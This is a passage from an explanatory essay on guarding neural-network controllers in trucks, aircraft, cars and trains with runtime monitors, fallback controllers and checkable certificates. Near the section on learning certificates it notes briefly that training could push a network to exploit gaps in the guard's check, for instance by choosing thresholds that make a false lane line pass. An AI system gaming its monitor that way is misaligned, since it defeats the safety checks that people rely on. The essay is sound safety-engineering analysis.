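Suppose a driverless truck is heading straight for a wall at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h (the figures are invented). The fallback is full braking, which slows the truck by at least 5 metres per second every second. The engine can speed it up by at most 2 metres per second every second. The guard measures the truck's speed and its distance from the wall ten times a second, and the brakes take effect within 0.4 seconds of a command. Up to half a second can therefore pass between a reading that looked fine and the moment the truck starts to slow.

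If the truck held its speed, it would cover 5 metres in that half second and another 10 while braking, or 15 metres in all. But the guard can't assume that the truck will hold its speed, because the main controller might do anything. The worst it can do is accelerate as hard as the engine allows. The truck would then cover 5.25 metres in the half second and reach 11 metres per second, and it would need a further 12.1 metres to stop. The guard must therefore take over at 17.35 metres. For a speed v, a delay t, a maximum acceleration a and a braking rate b, the general rule is:

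takeover distance = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

This works whatever the main controller proposes, so the controller could be a neural network, an expert driver or a random-number generator. At the last reading before the guard takes over, the truck is still farther from the wall than the takeover distance for its speed. A tenth of a second later, the guard detects that the truck is too close and orders the brakes, which take effect within another 0.4 seconds. No commands during that half second could take the truck farther, or leave it going faster, than full acceleration would, and the formula already allows for full acceleration. So the truck stops before the wall as long as it starts out beyond the takeover distance.

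In the same example, a truck 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second is in the safe region, since it hasn't hit anything. But it is outside the recovery region, because it would need 10 metres to stop even if the brakes engaged instantly.

But the proof depends on the brakes. If a wet surface reduces the braking rate from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, a truck that the guard starts braking 17.35 metres from the wall can hit it at about 7 metres per second. The designer would have to increase the takeover distance to 25.4 metres or show that the surface stays dry. As with the wheels and rails at Norwich Road, somebody has to keep checking the assumed braking rate after the machine goes into use.

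A guard also has a drawback when nothing is wrong. A good main controller might plan to brake smoothly at 14 metres, but the guard takes over first. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that a monitor discards any output it considers unacceptable, even one smarter than a conventional algorithm would produce. With a larger safety margin, the owner benefits less from the network.

### Keeping the trusted base small

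Jackson and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as an example of a guarded controller. Its complex controller can deliver highly optimised behaviour over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's flight limits. People wrote both sets of control laws, so the 777 is a precedent for guarding a complex controller with a simpler one, but not for using a neural network as the complex controller.

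The economic argument for such a design is that high confidence in software is extremely expensive. According to Jackson and colleagues, conventional software might cost $10 to $50 per line, while NASA's flight software has cost more than $1,000 per line, even without formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). Their example of a formally verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do) with about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof was about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years to write by hand.

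That is 20 lines of proof for every line of code, and at most 400 lines of verified code per person per year. At the same rate, a million-line program would take at least 2,500 person-years. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the difficulty of a proof may not grow in proportion to the length of the program, and better tools reduce the labour. But a designer who has the choice will prefer proving a few thousand lines to proving a few million. Jackson and colleagues question whether verifying the machine-learned parts of a car is feasible at all.

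A system's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be safe, whatever the other parts do. A guard is useful because it can make this base small, but the designer has to show that everything else is outside it. If the main controller can overwrite the guard's memory or use up its processing time, then the main controller is part of the trusted base. The base also includes the guard's sensors, the brakes and the software that keeps the two controllers apart. Some engineers have used seL4 for this separation on drones that run trusted and untrusted software side by side.

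### Experiments with neural controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built a guard around a neural network that balances a pole. The pole swings freely at the end of a horizontal arm, and a motor turns the arm to keep the pole upright. The network was small, with 769 adjustable numbers, and they trained it in a simulator that gave the pole random pushes. The fallback was a standard controller that multiplies each part of the error by a fixed number.

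The state of this machine consists of four numbers: the angles of the arm and the pole, and how fast each is changing. The team approximated the fallback's recovery region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in four dimensions:

xᵀPx < 1

Here x is the list of four numbers, and P is a table of 16 numbers that the team computed to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The expression on the left works as an index of instability, which is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The guard checked the index every 2 milliseconds and switched to the fallback when the index reached 1. It returned control to the network only when the index had dropped below 0.1.

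When the team gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The guard switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds, while the round trip to the network and back took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The guard also switched to the fallback if the network's output arrived late.

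Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their guard. It checked where the pole was, rather than where the next command would send it, so in principle a single bad command could move the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback couldn't recover. They write that a guarantee requires the guard to predict one step ahead. They left this out because the computer had little spare processing time, the ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. To check the ellipsoid, they simulated many states on its boundary and varied the physical model by 5%. The fallback recovered from every state tested, though Nesti and colleagues note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

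So even for a laboratory pendulum, the case for the guard rested partly on nothing having gone wrong in trials. The team could have closed the gap with a faster computer, and the truck's takeover distance already includes the equivalent allowance, so this doesn't refute the approach, but it shows that a guard needs its own careful justification. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that how well a designer can describe the recovery region limits how good the switching rule can be.

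The recovery region becomes harder to describe as the surroundings get more complicated. Nesti and colleagues also put a guard on a small rover that drove along a corridor with obstacles. They used safety zones based on laser-scanner distances instead of calculating a recovery region, and they report that the fallback prevented faults there too.

### Guards in flight

Hobbs and colleagues, two of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a network would fly an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. Their guard is a filter rather than a switch. It looks at all the commands that would satisfy the safety constraints and picks the one closest to what the network wanted:

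choose u to minimise ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to every safety constraint

If the network's command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the network commands a turn that would bring the aircraft too close to its leader, the filter replaces it with the nearest turn that wouldn't. This interferes less than a switch and makes the flight smoother. The plan also included the test aircraft's existing protection system as a second guard and a safety pilot who could take control at any time. The team limited the test to daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic nearby except a photographer's aircraft.

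In a companion analysis, *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter like this could help a network meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. In the two sections they examined, they found two criteria that designers could not practically meet by verifying the network itself. An argument about the filter could satisfy the criterion on the plan for verifying the system's functions. It could only partly satisfy the criterion that requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, because a filter covers only the hazards that its constraints rule out. For example, a filter that prevents collisions doesn't stop the network from running the aircraft out of fuel. The designer still needs a complete list of hazards and, for each one, a guard or some other argument.

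The Air Force has flown learned controllers behind a guard since late 2022, in a modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft to carry machine learning. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said every flight test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

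*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during them.

This is the best practical evidence for the guard view, because the engineers could keep rewriting the experimental software while relying on protection they had understood for decades. It is weaker evidence for machines without a pilot, because the safety trips end by handing control to a highly trained person. The pilots' record also doesn't show how often the automatic trips intervened, so it doesn't separate the guard's contribution from the network's own good behaviour.

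In July 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision (DARPA, 2026). On the X-62A, the Air Force has also tested an outside supplier's agent with updated safety constraints, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes as a way to keep autonomous systems within limits that the operator sets.

### Cars with two driving systems

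In 2016 the only guard on NVIDIA's steering network was the human driver. A decade later NVIDIA supplies driving software that runs two systems in parallel, starting with the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the main driving, and a "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" goes back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system", according to TechInformed.

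This resembles Simplex but has a different trigger. A Simplex guard switches when the machine reaches a physical boundary the designer worked out beforehand. Huang described a switch that depends on confidence, but a neural network can give a wrong answer with a very high confidence score. Nesti and colleagues point out that tiny malicious changes to an image can cause this. If the car relied on this switch for its safety, the designer would have to justify the evaluator as well as the simpler system.

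NVIDIA's guardrails also include functions that can act without a drop in the network's confidence. In June 2026 NVIDIA described deterministic, rule-based functions for robotaxis, such as automatic emergency braking, which engineers can analyse and keep within defined bounds. But the same layer includes perception, so there is much more to explain than in the truck's guard, which needed only two measurements.

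NVIDIA's announcement for the CLA contains no figures on how often the classical system corrects the network. It mentions the car's five-star rating from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, but that rating covers the whole car. The CLA's system is only driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it and is the last guard. For robotaxis, which have no driver, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* promises "independent safety checks" on the company's latest driving model. The value of that independence depends on whether the checks can detect what is on the road correctly when the model does not.

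### When the guard has to interpret the scene

If the obstacle in the truck example were a child instead of a wall, the formula would still give the correct takeover distance, but the guard would now need the child's position. If that came from a neural network that misclassified the child as a shadow, the guard might treat the next 60 metres of road as clear and approve full acceleration. The proof that the guard always brakes in time would still be valid, but only for the road as represented in the network's output.

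This is the main objection to the guard view, and Bloomfield and Rushby respond to it by dividing guarded systems into two classes. An assuredly guarded system has a guard that uses no AI for perception or action, so engineers can justify it by conventional means. An unassuredly guarded system has a guard that depends on AI, usually for perception. Engineers may be able to verify that such a guard applies its rules correctly, but they can't be confident that the system is safe.

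Their example of an assuredly guarded system is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted volume of airspace, called a geofence. Conventional navigation can detect when the drone is about to leave, and conventional guidance can turn it back. The AI may fly the drone in any way inside the fence. This works only because the designer has set up the operation so that the guard has to monitor only the drone's position. If people might be in that airspace or underneath it, the designer needs a different safety claim and a different guard.

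Designers can sometimes make this kind of guard possible by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, so that it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians and other traffic. Winther and Fredriksen propose having cars follow a cable laid in the road, which would take a few lines of conventional code. These are good solutions where someone controls the route, but they don't help much with a car that is supposed to go anywhere, because laying cable under every street is unrealistic.

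The obvious guard for such a car is emergency braking based on radar and simple rules, but forward collisions are only one hazard among many. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents by human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent any side-on collisions at intersections. Braking can itself be dangerous on a fast road, and a stationary car can also cause harm. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews.

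Some engineers reply that a guard doesn't need to recognise 37 kinds of accident, because in the last second a car can only brake or swerve. This reply has some force, since a short list of responses is easier to justify than a full theory of driving. But the guard still has to choose the right response and detect the danger early enough for it to work. Better perception would give it more time, so designers are tempted to add the neural networks they were trying to keep out of the guard.

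### Several guards in layers

Bloomfield and Rushby propose using several guards of different kinds, as nuclear power plants do. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in if the plant drifts towards the edge of its normal range, and a separate shutdown system stops the reactor if all else fails. Engineers base their case for the plant's safety on the shutdown system. The limitation system is there mainly to make emergency shutdowns rarer, because they are disruptive and expensive.

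In a car, a network would do the driving, a second AI system would monitor for danger, and a conventional emergency system would be the backup. Suppose the driving network classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system doesn't recognise boxes, so it would brake hard at the last moment. The second AI system would also detect an unclassified obstruction, but from farther away, and could change lanes before the emergency system had to act.

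It is tempting to claim more for this arrangement. If the main system and a guard each fail once in 10,000 demands, they would seem to fail together only once in 100 million. But that calculation assumes that the failures are independent. The correct formula is:

P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(guard fails, given that the main system has failed)

The second probability may be far higher than one in 10,000, because the situations in which the main system fails are often hard for the guard too. If the guard fails in one in ten of those situations, the two fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times the rate that simple multiplication gives.

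Bloomfield and Rushby describe a situation that might defeat every layer. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving Cruise car, which then dragged them for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such an event, so it could be missing from the training data of every network, even if different teams trained them on different data. Engineers also seem to keep finding new hard cases, however many they collect.

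No feasible test can establish that the failures are independent, either. Testers would have to observe the two systems failing together, and if that happens once in 100 million demands, they would need hundreds of millions of demands to measure it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they deny that anyone can put a trustworthy number on the benefit in a particular case. They therefore use the AI layers to support only the modest claim that the backup won't have to intervene too often, and base the safety claim on the backup.

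This is a sound way to use an unexplained component, but the whole case for safety then depends on a conventional backup, and nobody has yet shown that one is good enough for city driving. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several specialised backups, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and non-AI cameras with speed control for open highways. A detector would choose between them, and the designer would have to justify the detector too. Jackson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think a car's guard that is simple enough to verify can't interpret the scene well enough to prevent collisions without needless braking, so they would make the main controller supply the evidence for the guard to check.

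## Certified control: a controller that must show evidence for each action

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the guard a simplified perception system of its own. The idea attracted them at first, but they concluded that a car's guard needs three properties and can have only two of them at once:

- Verifiable: it is small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when the proposed action really is dangerous.
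- Sensitive: it prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions, rather than just making some of them less severe.

A verifiable guard can be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening. A guard that is both seems to need sophisticated perception, which nobody knows how to verify.

Their example is a guard that looks for obstacles with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Snowflakes also reflect the pulses. A simple guard could brake when the share of reflections from within the car's stopping distance passes a threshold. Suppose falling snow accounts for 15% of the reflections and a motorcycle for 5% (the figures are invented). Whatever the threshold, the guard would either miss the motorcycle or stop the car whenever it snows. A filter that distinguishes snowflakes from solid objects would solve this,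 but the guard would then contain an algorithm that is hard to verify. Jackson and colleagues use thresholds of 10% and 90% and attribute the needless braking to the higher one. That looks like a mistake, since a guard with a 90% threshold would hardly ever brake, but the problem doesn't depend on those figures.

They present this as an argument rather than a proof, and an ordinary guard can do more than it suggests. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues observed that a guard against collisions needs to know only how near an object is and which stretch of road it blocks, not what the object is. They used an algorithm without neural networks that works up each vertical column of LiDAR readings and marks an obstacle where the slope between readings changes sharply. From the geometry they derived how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at each distance,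 and from that the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. In their simulation this speed was about 64 km/h. Below it, when they made the main perception system miss a vehicle ahead, the guarded car did as well as one that braked from the start. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) adds that people can understand limits of this kind but often can't understand those of a trained network.

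Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. Automatic scoring passed all but 163. They inspected those by hand and attributed every failure to inaccurate labels or the scoring method, so the algorithm had missed nothing.

In clear weather, then, a guard with its own perception can be both verifiable and sensitive. But the guarantee assumes that dust, smoke, fog and rain don't interfere with the laser, except to the extent that the car slows down to allow for a shorter range. The researchers estimate that haze cuts the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. Their analysis also leaves out the parts of the algorithm that suppress false alarms, so they can't guarantee tolerance, and the car might still brake for snowflakes.

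### What the controller has to hand over

Certified control takes the job of interpretation away from the guard. Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, proposed that the main controller should give the guard a certificate, a package of evidence that its next action is safe. The process has five steps:

1. Before the car goes on the road, the designers decide what evidence would show that a given kind of action is safe. They write out the argument from the evidence to safety, and program the guard to check that the evidence meets its conditions.
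2. As the car drives, each sensor adds a digital signature to its readings, so that the guard can detect any later change.
3. The main controller interprets the readings in whatever way its makers like, including with neural networks, and chooses an action.
4. It puts together the certificate, which contains the proposed action, a selection of signed readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines in a camera image.
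5. The guard checks the signatures and the conditions. If everything passes, the action goes ahead. If not, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop, according to the project page *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars* from MIT's computer science laboratory.

Each certificate is in effect a small safety case that the guard checks at run time. The main controller can choose which sensor readings to submit but can't make any up. If the designers' argument is sound, even a malicious controller can't get an unsafe action approved. The trusted base therefore no longer includes the main perception and planning software, though it still includes the sensors, the guard, the fallback and the machinery that works the steering and brakes.

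The signatures need not cause long delays. In her MIT thesis, *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Valerie Richmond timed four ways of signing and verifying 100 LiDAR readings. The widely used RSA method took about half a second, which is too slow for a scanner that completes a scan every 50 milliseconds. A simpler method, in which the sensor and the guard share a secret key, took 1.4 milliseconds.

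### Why checking is easier than finding

Certified control relies on the fact that an answer can be easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can check it with one multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the person who found the answer used skill, luck or a method that nobody understands. Similarly, the main controller has to find an action, which may take sophisticated and unverified software, while the guard only has to check it.

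Richmond's clearest example is finding the surface of the road in a LiDAR scan. Her main controller repeatedly picked three readings at random, calculated the plane through them and counted how many other readings lay on it. Finding a good plane and gathering evidence for it sometimes took more than 20 seconds, which is far too slow for a car. The guard checked the result in about a millisecond.

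Not every answer comes with evidence that is easy to check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two diagrams of dots and lines have the same pattern of connections. If they do, a list that matches the dots of one to the dots of the other is easy to check. If they don't, the obvious way to check is to try every possible matching. Some methods can check such answers with a very high probability of being right, but a designer can't assume that every judgement about safety comes with compact evidence. LiDAR makes the claim "there is no obstacle ahead" checkable, even though it is a negative claim like "the diagrams don't match", because every reflection from a distant surface is evidence that the line between the scanner and that surface is empty.

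### A LiDAR certificate in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and the main controller proposes to carry on. With the same half-second delay and braking rate as the truck in the earlier example, the car needs 30 metres to stop.

The certificate has to show that the lane is clear for that distance. The guard works with an imaginary upright rectangle 30 metres ahead, 3.6 metres wide and reaching from 0.3 to 1.8 metres above the road. For every reading in the certificate, it calculates where the line from the scanner crosses the plane of this rectangle. If a pulse reflects off a wall 60 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, for instance, its line crosses the plane 1 metre to the right. The guard then makes three kinds of check:

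- Distance: every reading comes from at least 30 metres ahead.
- Spread: the crossing points cover the whole rectangle. The top row is at or above its upper edge, the bottom row is at or below its lower edge, and every row extends from the left side to the right.
- Density: neighbouring points in a row are at most 20 cm apart, neighbouring rows are at most 30 cm apart, and no point is more than 5 cm above or below the stated height of its row.

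The main controller needs at least six rows of 19 readings to pass, or 114 in total.

According to the appendix to Jackson and colleagues' paper, if the certificate passes, no obstacle within 30 metres can be both wider than the largest gap within a row and taller than the largest gap between rows plus the permitted deviation. With these figures, that rules out anything both more than 20 cm wide and more than 35 cm tall.

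The height limit appears to be slightly too low. The points in one row could all be 5 cm too high while those in the row below are 5 cm too low. That would leave a gap of 40 cm, and an object 38 cm tall would fit into it. The designer should therefore count the deviation twice and raise the claimed limit to 40 cm. The error is small and easy to fix, and an outsider can find it because the whole argument is written down.

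These limits apply to the object's outline as it appears on the plane 30 metres away. A nearer object has a larger outline, so at 15 metres the limits are 10 cm and 20 cm.

Now suppose a child 30 cm wide is standing 20 metres ahead, and the main controller mistakes the child for snow. If it submits any readings from the child, the distance check fails. If it leaves them all out, the lower rows have a hole 45 cm wide, and the density check fails. If it invents readings to fill the hole, their signatures are wrong. Richmond goes through the same options with a mailbox and concludes that the controller can't hide it.

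The check needs many more readings at higher speeds. In an earlier version of their paper, Jackson and colleagues describe a setting that excludes obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, the same setting excludes only obstacles at least 90 cm wide, so it would rule out a car in the lane ahead but not a motorcycle.

### Confetti and plastic cables

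The team tested this certificate on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a 16-row LiDAR scanner. They dropped confetti in front of the scanner to simulate snow. The main controller treated readings with few close neighbours as snow and left them out, and the guard accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. The team then used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the main controller to wrongly filter them out. This left a gap too wide to pass the density check, so the guard rejected the certificate.

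Jackson and colleagues write that the confetti test establishes some sensitivity and the cable test reasonable tolerance, but by their own definitions the two terms are swapped. Letting the car continue through harmless confetti is tolerance, and stopping it for the cables is sensitivity. Richmond's thesis uses the older names "honesty" and "soundness" for these properties and matches them to the tests correctly.

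The guard has 32 lines of code. The team proved by hand that it accepts only certificates that meet the specification. They also used Z3, a program that looks for counterexamples to logical statements, to check a lemma behind the size limit. The lemma is that if neighboring points along a line are at most δ apart, and the points come within δ of both ends, then any stretch longer than δ contains at least one of them. Z3 found no counterexample for any number of points from 3 to 99. But the lemma covers only one dimension, so this check couldn't expose the error in the height limit. The proven version also differed slightly from the one on the car, whose guard had to sort the readings. Moving that task to the main controller made the guard shorter and the proof almost trivial.

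The main controller has 2,162 lines, nearly 70 times as many as the guard. The team wrote only 98 of them, and the rest belong to two general-purpose libraries. The total is a reasonable measure of how much code the design keeps out of the trusted base, but not of how much harder it is to filter snow than to check for gaps. A real car's perception software would make the difference in size much larger.

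Two trials on a model car show that the guard can tell one safe scene from one dangerous one. They can't show how often it would stop a real car unnecessarily or miss a hazard. The trials used a fixed stopping distance, based on the car's top speed, and the only action the car could justify was continuing ahead. The distances were short, which puts the LiDAR readings close together. An unnecessary stop, harmless in the laboratory, could cause a crash on a motorway. The trials left out the signatures, which the team had tested only in simulation. According to MIT CSAIL, the team had also successfully tested the LiDAR guard in CARLA, a driving simulator, by April 2022.

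A deeper weakness of the snow example is that an ordinary guard could probably handle it. Richmond's main controller discards all readings from closer than the stopping distance, whether they come from snow or a solid object, and the guard then looks for gaps in what is left. A guard connected directly to the LiDAR could do both itself. It would have to sort through more than 25,000 readings instead of about 70, but it would not need to tell snow from solid objects. The three-way conflict affects a guard that counts nearby reflections much more than one that looks for gaps between distant ones. The case for certificates is stronger where the evidence is hard to find, as with the road surface or the lane lines.

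### Why the design has to be justifiable

Certified control depends on justifiable design because the designers must first state what makes an action safe and which readings would show it. If they can't, they have no check to program into the guard, and the main controller has nothing to certify. NVIDIA's steering network, for instance, did not output the lane's position or whether the road was clear, so a guard would have had nothing to check.

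However, designers need to justify only each action, not the main controller's whole design, because the guard never examines how the controller reached its decision. Engineers could let an end-to-end network steer the car and add a separate program that works out the path the car would follow under each proposed command and selects LiDAR readings to show that the path is clear. These certificates would be as good as any others, even though nobody could explain the network.

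This arrangement has two difficulties. First, a clear path may still lead through a red light or into the oncoming lane, and the designers need a checkable claim for every such hazard. Second, a network that chooses actions for unknown reasons may often choose ones that the separate program can't support, and then the car would keep stopping.

*Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives some idea of how serious this second difficulty could be. It describes a planner for robots that must move through tight spaces and stop within a few centimetres of a goal. A verifier checks a certificate for each proposed motion, including proof that the robot can brake safely. Zheng and colleagues also tried to certify routes from other planners. The most successful of these found a route for 119 of 139 tasks, but only 13 of the tasks ended with a certificate. With their own planner, which they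 designed around the certificate, 61 did. The tasks had tight tolerances and a 15-second limit, and they assume that the robot's map of obstacles already errs on the side of caution, so the proportions won't carry over to cars. But the results suggest that a controller may have to be designed for certification if it is to be useful, even where safety doesn't require it.

### Networks that make checkable claims

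Jackson and colleagues' requirement allows learned components. They applied certified control to openpilot, a driver-assistance system that finds lane lines with a neural network. The certificate contained the camera image and two curves representing the lines. The guard checked that the curves were parallel and the right distance apart, then used conventional image processing to check that they matched markings in the image. On recordings of real drives, the guard caught several errors by the network, though openpilot corrected each within a few seconds. The check took 0.18 seconds on average, which is too slow for a production car, and it failed when other vehicles hid the lines or the paint had faded.

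Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and some Teslas have swerved towards barriers, apparently for this reason. So the team added LiDAR readings to the certificate to show that the lines lay on the ground. In a test with coloured tape, one of the two "lane lines" was on a raised platform. The pair looked plausible in the camera image, but the guard rejected them.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, used the same approach for a neural network that recognises signs in a railway yard. One sign means stop and two others permit the train to pass, and they differ mainly in the angle of two semicircles. The network's certificate contained the image, the type of sign and a box around the sign. The guard checked the box for two shapes of similar size at the expected angle. On 28,283 artificial images, three versions of the network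 made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections each. With the guard, they made between zero and three each. The system also found fewer of the real signs with the guard, and for the smallest network the share fell from 58% to 50%. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified the guard's code.

A year later, in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024), their group connected the detector and the guard to a simulated train. In 500 runs without any protection, the train always halted at once for a stop sign that wasn't there, which was safe but useless. The guard removed every false detection and let the train move, but only 63% of the runs were free of dangerous situations. With a different protection, which used a map of where signals should be, the figure was 83%. With both protections, it fell back to 63%.

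They traced the drop to correct detections that the guard had rejected. If a signal changed to stop and the guard rejected the detection, the train could run past the signal. Jackson and colleagues' car, by contrast, needs a certificate to keep going, so a rejection makes it stop. The train's guard also required evidence for stop signals, so a rejection could remove the reason for stopping. Exempting stop signals from the check raised the figure to 80% when the map was also in use, but without the map the train was again unable to move. Certificates give the protection that Jackson and colleagues intended only if the guard requires them for the dangerous action and the machine has a safe alternative.

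### Could a network learn to produce certificates?

The guard doesn't depend on where a certificate comes from, so an end-to-end network could in principle produce one itself by outputting a selection of signed readings along with its steering command. The guard's verdict could also be used in training, by rewarding the network when it both drives well and gets its certificates accepted. The makers would know why each approved action met the guard's conditions, even if they never learned how the network selected the readings.

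Training would also push the network towards any certificate that passes, including those that exploit gaps in the check. Jackson and colleagues designed the LiDAR check with a malicious controller in mind, so it should hold up fairly well. The lane check is more vulnerable because its design lets the main controller supply the brightness thresholds for processing the image, and a network might learn to choose thresholds that make a false line look real.

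Other researchers already train controllers and certificates together, but their certificate is a mathematical function that gives every state of the machine a number. The number is negative in every unsafe state and must not fall as the machine moves, so a machine that starts with a positive number stays safe. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes a monitor that looks for violations of these conditions while the machine runs and uses them to repair the controller and the function. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the states the machine is about to reach, so that a fail-safe can take over in time, and its case study is a satellite approaching another spacecraft. These methods show that a network can learn to give checkable evidence for its control decisions. But they take the machine's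 state, such as its position and speed, as given, and a car's guard would need perception to know where everything else was.

The requirement therefore rules out a network for which nobody can state a checkable claim about the safety of its actions. Whether the network learned in separate stages or end to end matters less.

### What a certificate leaves uncovered

A LiDAR certificate covers only size and shape. A paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same gap in the readings, so the guard will stop the car for either. The guard may also approve an action when a tall, thin pole is ahead, or a parking barrier that falls between two rows of the scan. Richmond says that a large obstacle shaped like a staircase could go almost undetected if its steps lined up badly with the rows. Signatures prove that a reading came from the sensor but not that it is accurate, so a highly reflective surface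 on the road could still mislead the guard. When a pulse hits nothing within range, the controller has no reflection to submit as evidence that the way is clear.

The guard also checks each certificate without any record of earlier ones, so an oncoming car 40 metres away would pass the 30-metre distance check even though the two cars might collide well before either could stop. Jackson and colleagues leave this for further work and suggest letting the guard accumulate evidence over successive frames.

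They are more concerned about bugs in the main controller. If a bug produces a bad certificate for a safe action, the guard will intervene unnecessarily. They think it sensible to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit this is harder to defend when stopping is itself risky. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut down after a numerical error shortly before the rocket was lost. It is uncertain whether the flight would have succeeded if the system had ignored the error.

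Jackson and colleagues argue that the gaps in the LiDAR certificate mean the guard guarantees less, but don't reduce confidence in what it does guarantee. This is fair for LiDAR, because the designers can say exactly which obstacles they have excluded, and anyone can object that the list is too short. It applies less well to cameras, because a LiDAR reading is physical evidence of empty space, while a pixel on its own gives no information about what is in front of the car. Lane lines are also a social convention, and checking that two curves look like a lane doesn't establish that other drivers will treat it as one.

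## The case for justifying the training and testing of a learned controller

A guard can check from laser readings that the road ahead is clear, but it has no comparable way to check that a red octagon behind a branch is a stop sign. People recognise stop signs without effort but can't write down the rule they use, so engineers train networks for the job. Supporters of the third response therefore see little point in asking for a design rationale for the weights, because nobody designed them. They think the safety case should consist of the test results and the reasons people can give for their choice of requirements, training data, type of network and tests.

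Bloomfield and Rushby described this kind of approach as the "trustworthiness" perspective and advised against relying on it. Regulators have been more receptive. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted self-driving vehicle rules that rely heavily on safety cases, and research for the American and European aviation authorities has moved in a similar direction.

### A stop-sign detector in six stages

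Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York describe a detailed version of this approach in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages, each of which produces one part of a safety case. Their example is a hypothetical network that finds stop signs in images from a car's camera. The network draws a box around each object and labels it, and other software combines the results from successive frames and decides whether to brake.

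The first stage connects the network to the hazards of the whole car. The claim is that the detector meets the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to it, in a particular car and a particular environment. The evidence is a hazard analysis of the vehicle, and the case states openly the assumption that this analysis found the right requirements. For stop signs there are three:

- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
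- It reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80 metres depends on the car's speed and brakes. In an invented example, a car travelling at 19 metres per second (68 km/h) takes one second to respond, then brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared, and needs 79 metres to stop.

The 95% is harder to justify. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from a careful and competent human driver, deciding how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, and accounting for how many signs the car will meet. Suppose the acceptable rate is one missed sign in 20,000. At 15 metres per second a car takes just over five seconds to cover 80 metres, so at ten frames a second the detector gets about 53 chances to see each sign. It would almost never miss a sign in every frame if it missed 5% of frames at random,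 but misses cluster because a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. In the worst case, the missed 5% of frames all belong to the same few signs, and the car misses one sign in 20, a thousand times the acceptable rate. The requirement prevents this only if testers apply it to each sign separately instead of averaging over all frames.

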